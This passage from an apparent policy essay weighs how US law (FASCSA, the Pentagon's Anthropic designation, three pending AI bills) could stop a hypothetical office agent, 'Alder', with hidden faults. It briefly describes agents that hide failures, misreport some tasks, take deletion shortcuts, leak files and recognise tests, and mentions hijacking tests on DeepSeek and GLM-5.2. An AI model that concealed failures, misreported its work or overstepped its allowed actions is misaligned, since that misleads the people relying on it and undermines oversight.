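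Comparison is harder when a danger appears only in rare conditions or when models recognise tests. The framing's most serious gap is still that it misses misalignment no outsider can exploit. A supporter can fairly answer that partial protection is better than none, and that some defences address both problems. For example, limiting what an agent may delete protects files from both a hijacker and the agent's own shortcuts. But if an agency records the problem as "prompt injection, patched", it may stop looking for misbehaviour that doesn't involve an attacker. Agencies could guard against that by also testing without an attacker and reporting the two results separately.

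### A power that can reach cautious developers

To use this framing, people who worry about AI safety would also have to support a broad reading of a power that the Pentagon has used against a company for insisting on safety limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Henderson wrote that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A developer in that position has a reason to train its models to refuse fewer requests.

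Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. The effect could extend to safety research. Much of the best evidence about misalignment comes from developers' tests of their own models, and a company that expects officials to treat a published flaw as grounds for exclusion will be tempted to publish less. Independent testing would help because it would produce evidence whether or not the company was candid.

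Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon's designation, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the Pentagon unsure what its software will do in an operation. That is a legitimate concern, and an agent that hides its failures creates the same uncertainty. But a customer can plan around openly stated limits, which it can't do with hidden failures. A sensible rule would therefore treat hidden failures as worse, but the D.C. Circuit's reading makes it easier to exclude a supplier that states its limits openly.

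Congress could fix this by amending FASCSA so that restrictions a vendor discloses in advance do not count as manipulation. The Section 4713 power expires at the end of 2033 unless Congress renews it, which gives Congress an occasion to reconsider the law.

### Whether only foreign models would suffer

An argument about adversaries may only draw more attention to the adversaries' products. The commerce secretary presented DeepSeek's hijacking results as a reason to distrust foreign AI, but no official of his rank treated the warnings about Grok as a reason to distrust American AI.

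Identical published tests for every model would make this harder. GLM-5.2 did well against known hijacking attacks, which shows that a test can produce a result that nationality would not have predicted. Officials could still treat the same score differently, and sometimes they would be right, because a hostile state can order a Chinese developer to make the next version worse. They should then give the state's control over the developer as their reason, not the score.

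### Three bills that need no adversary

The alternative is a law that lets the government stop a dangerous model regardless of who made it or whether anyone is attacking. Members of Congress had proposed three such laws by 4 December 2026, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026). None has passed. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

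| | What sets it apart | What it could mean for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act**, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator could block the agent as dangerous, but no fixed standard would tell Alder what it had to achieve |
| **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Testers might find both faults before any agency bought the agent |
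| **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, developer liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators could look for concealed failures during development, and people the agent harmed could make Alder pay |

These proposals avoid the hardest legal questions about Alder. Nobody would have to identify a "person" or decide whether training is manipulation. The proposals would cover a model that attacked strangers on its own initiative as well as one that obeyed a spy. Unlike the supply chain laws, they would also cover private customers.

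The difficulty then is deciding what counts as "dangerous". A regulator designed to stop catastrophes might reasonably decide that an office agent that misreports 3% of its tasks is a nuisance and leave it to the market. Approval before release would not automatically deal with faults that appear later. A regulator under political pressure could also misuse a blocking power as easily as a defence secretary can misuse FASCSA, so the same questions about evidence and appeals would arise again.

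The Constitution also limits what a regulator could demand. McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment protects much of what developers write about their models' values, so a law dictating those values would probably fail. Rules aimed at conduct are more likely to survive, so a regulator would have a stronger case for blocking Alder's agent for leaking files than for having the wrong principles. They add that the government has more freedom as a customer and may decline to buy models whose governing documents don't meet its specifications.

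The bills have little time, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed by then must start again in the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

In the meantime, a civilian agency that wanted to drop Alder's agent could rely on the Office of Management and Budget's existing rule against AI systems whose risks agencies cannot reduce enough. This would not require a new law or a link to an adversary. However, the rule did not stop the government from offering Grok to every agency.
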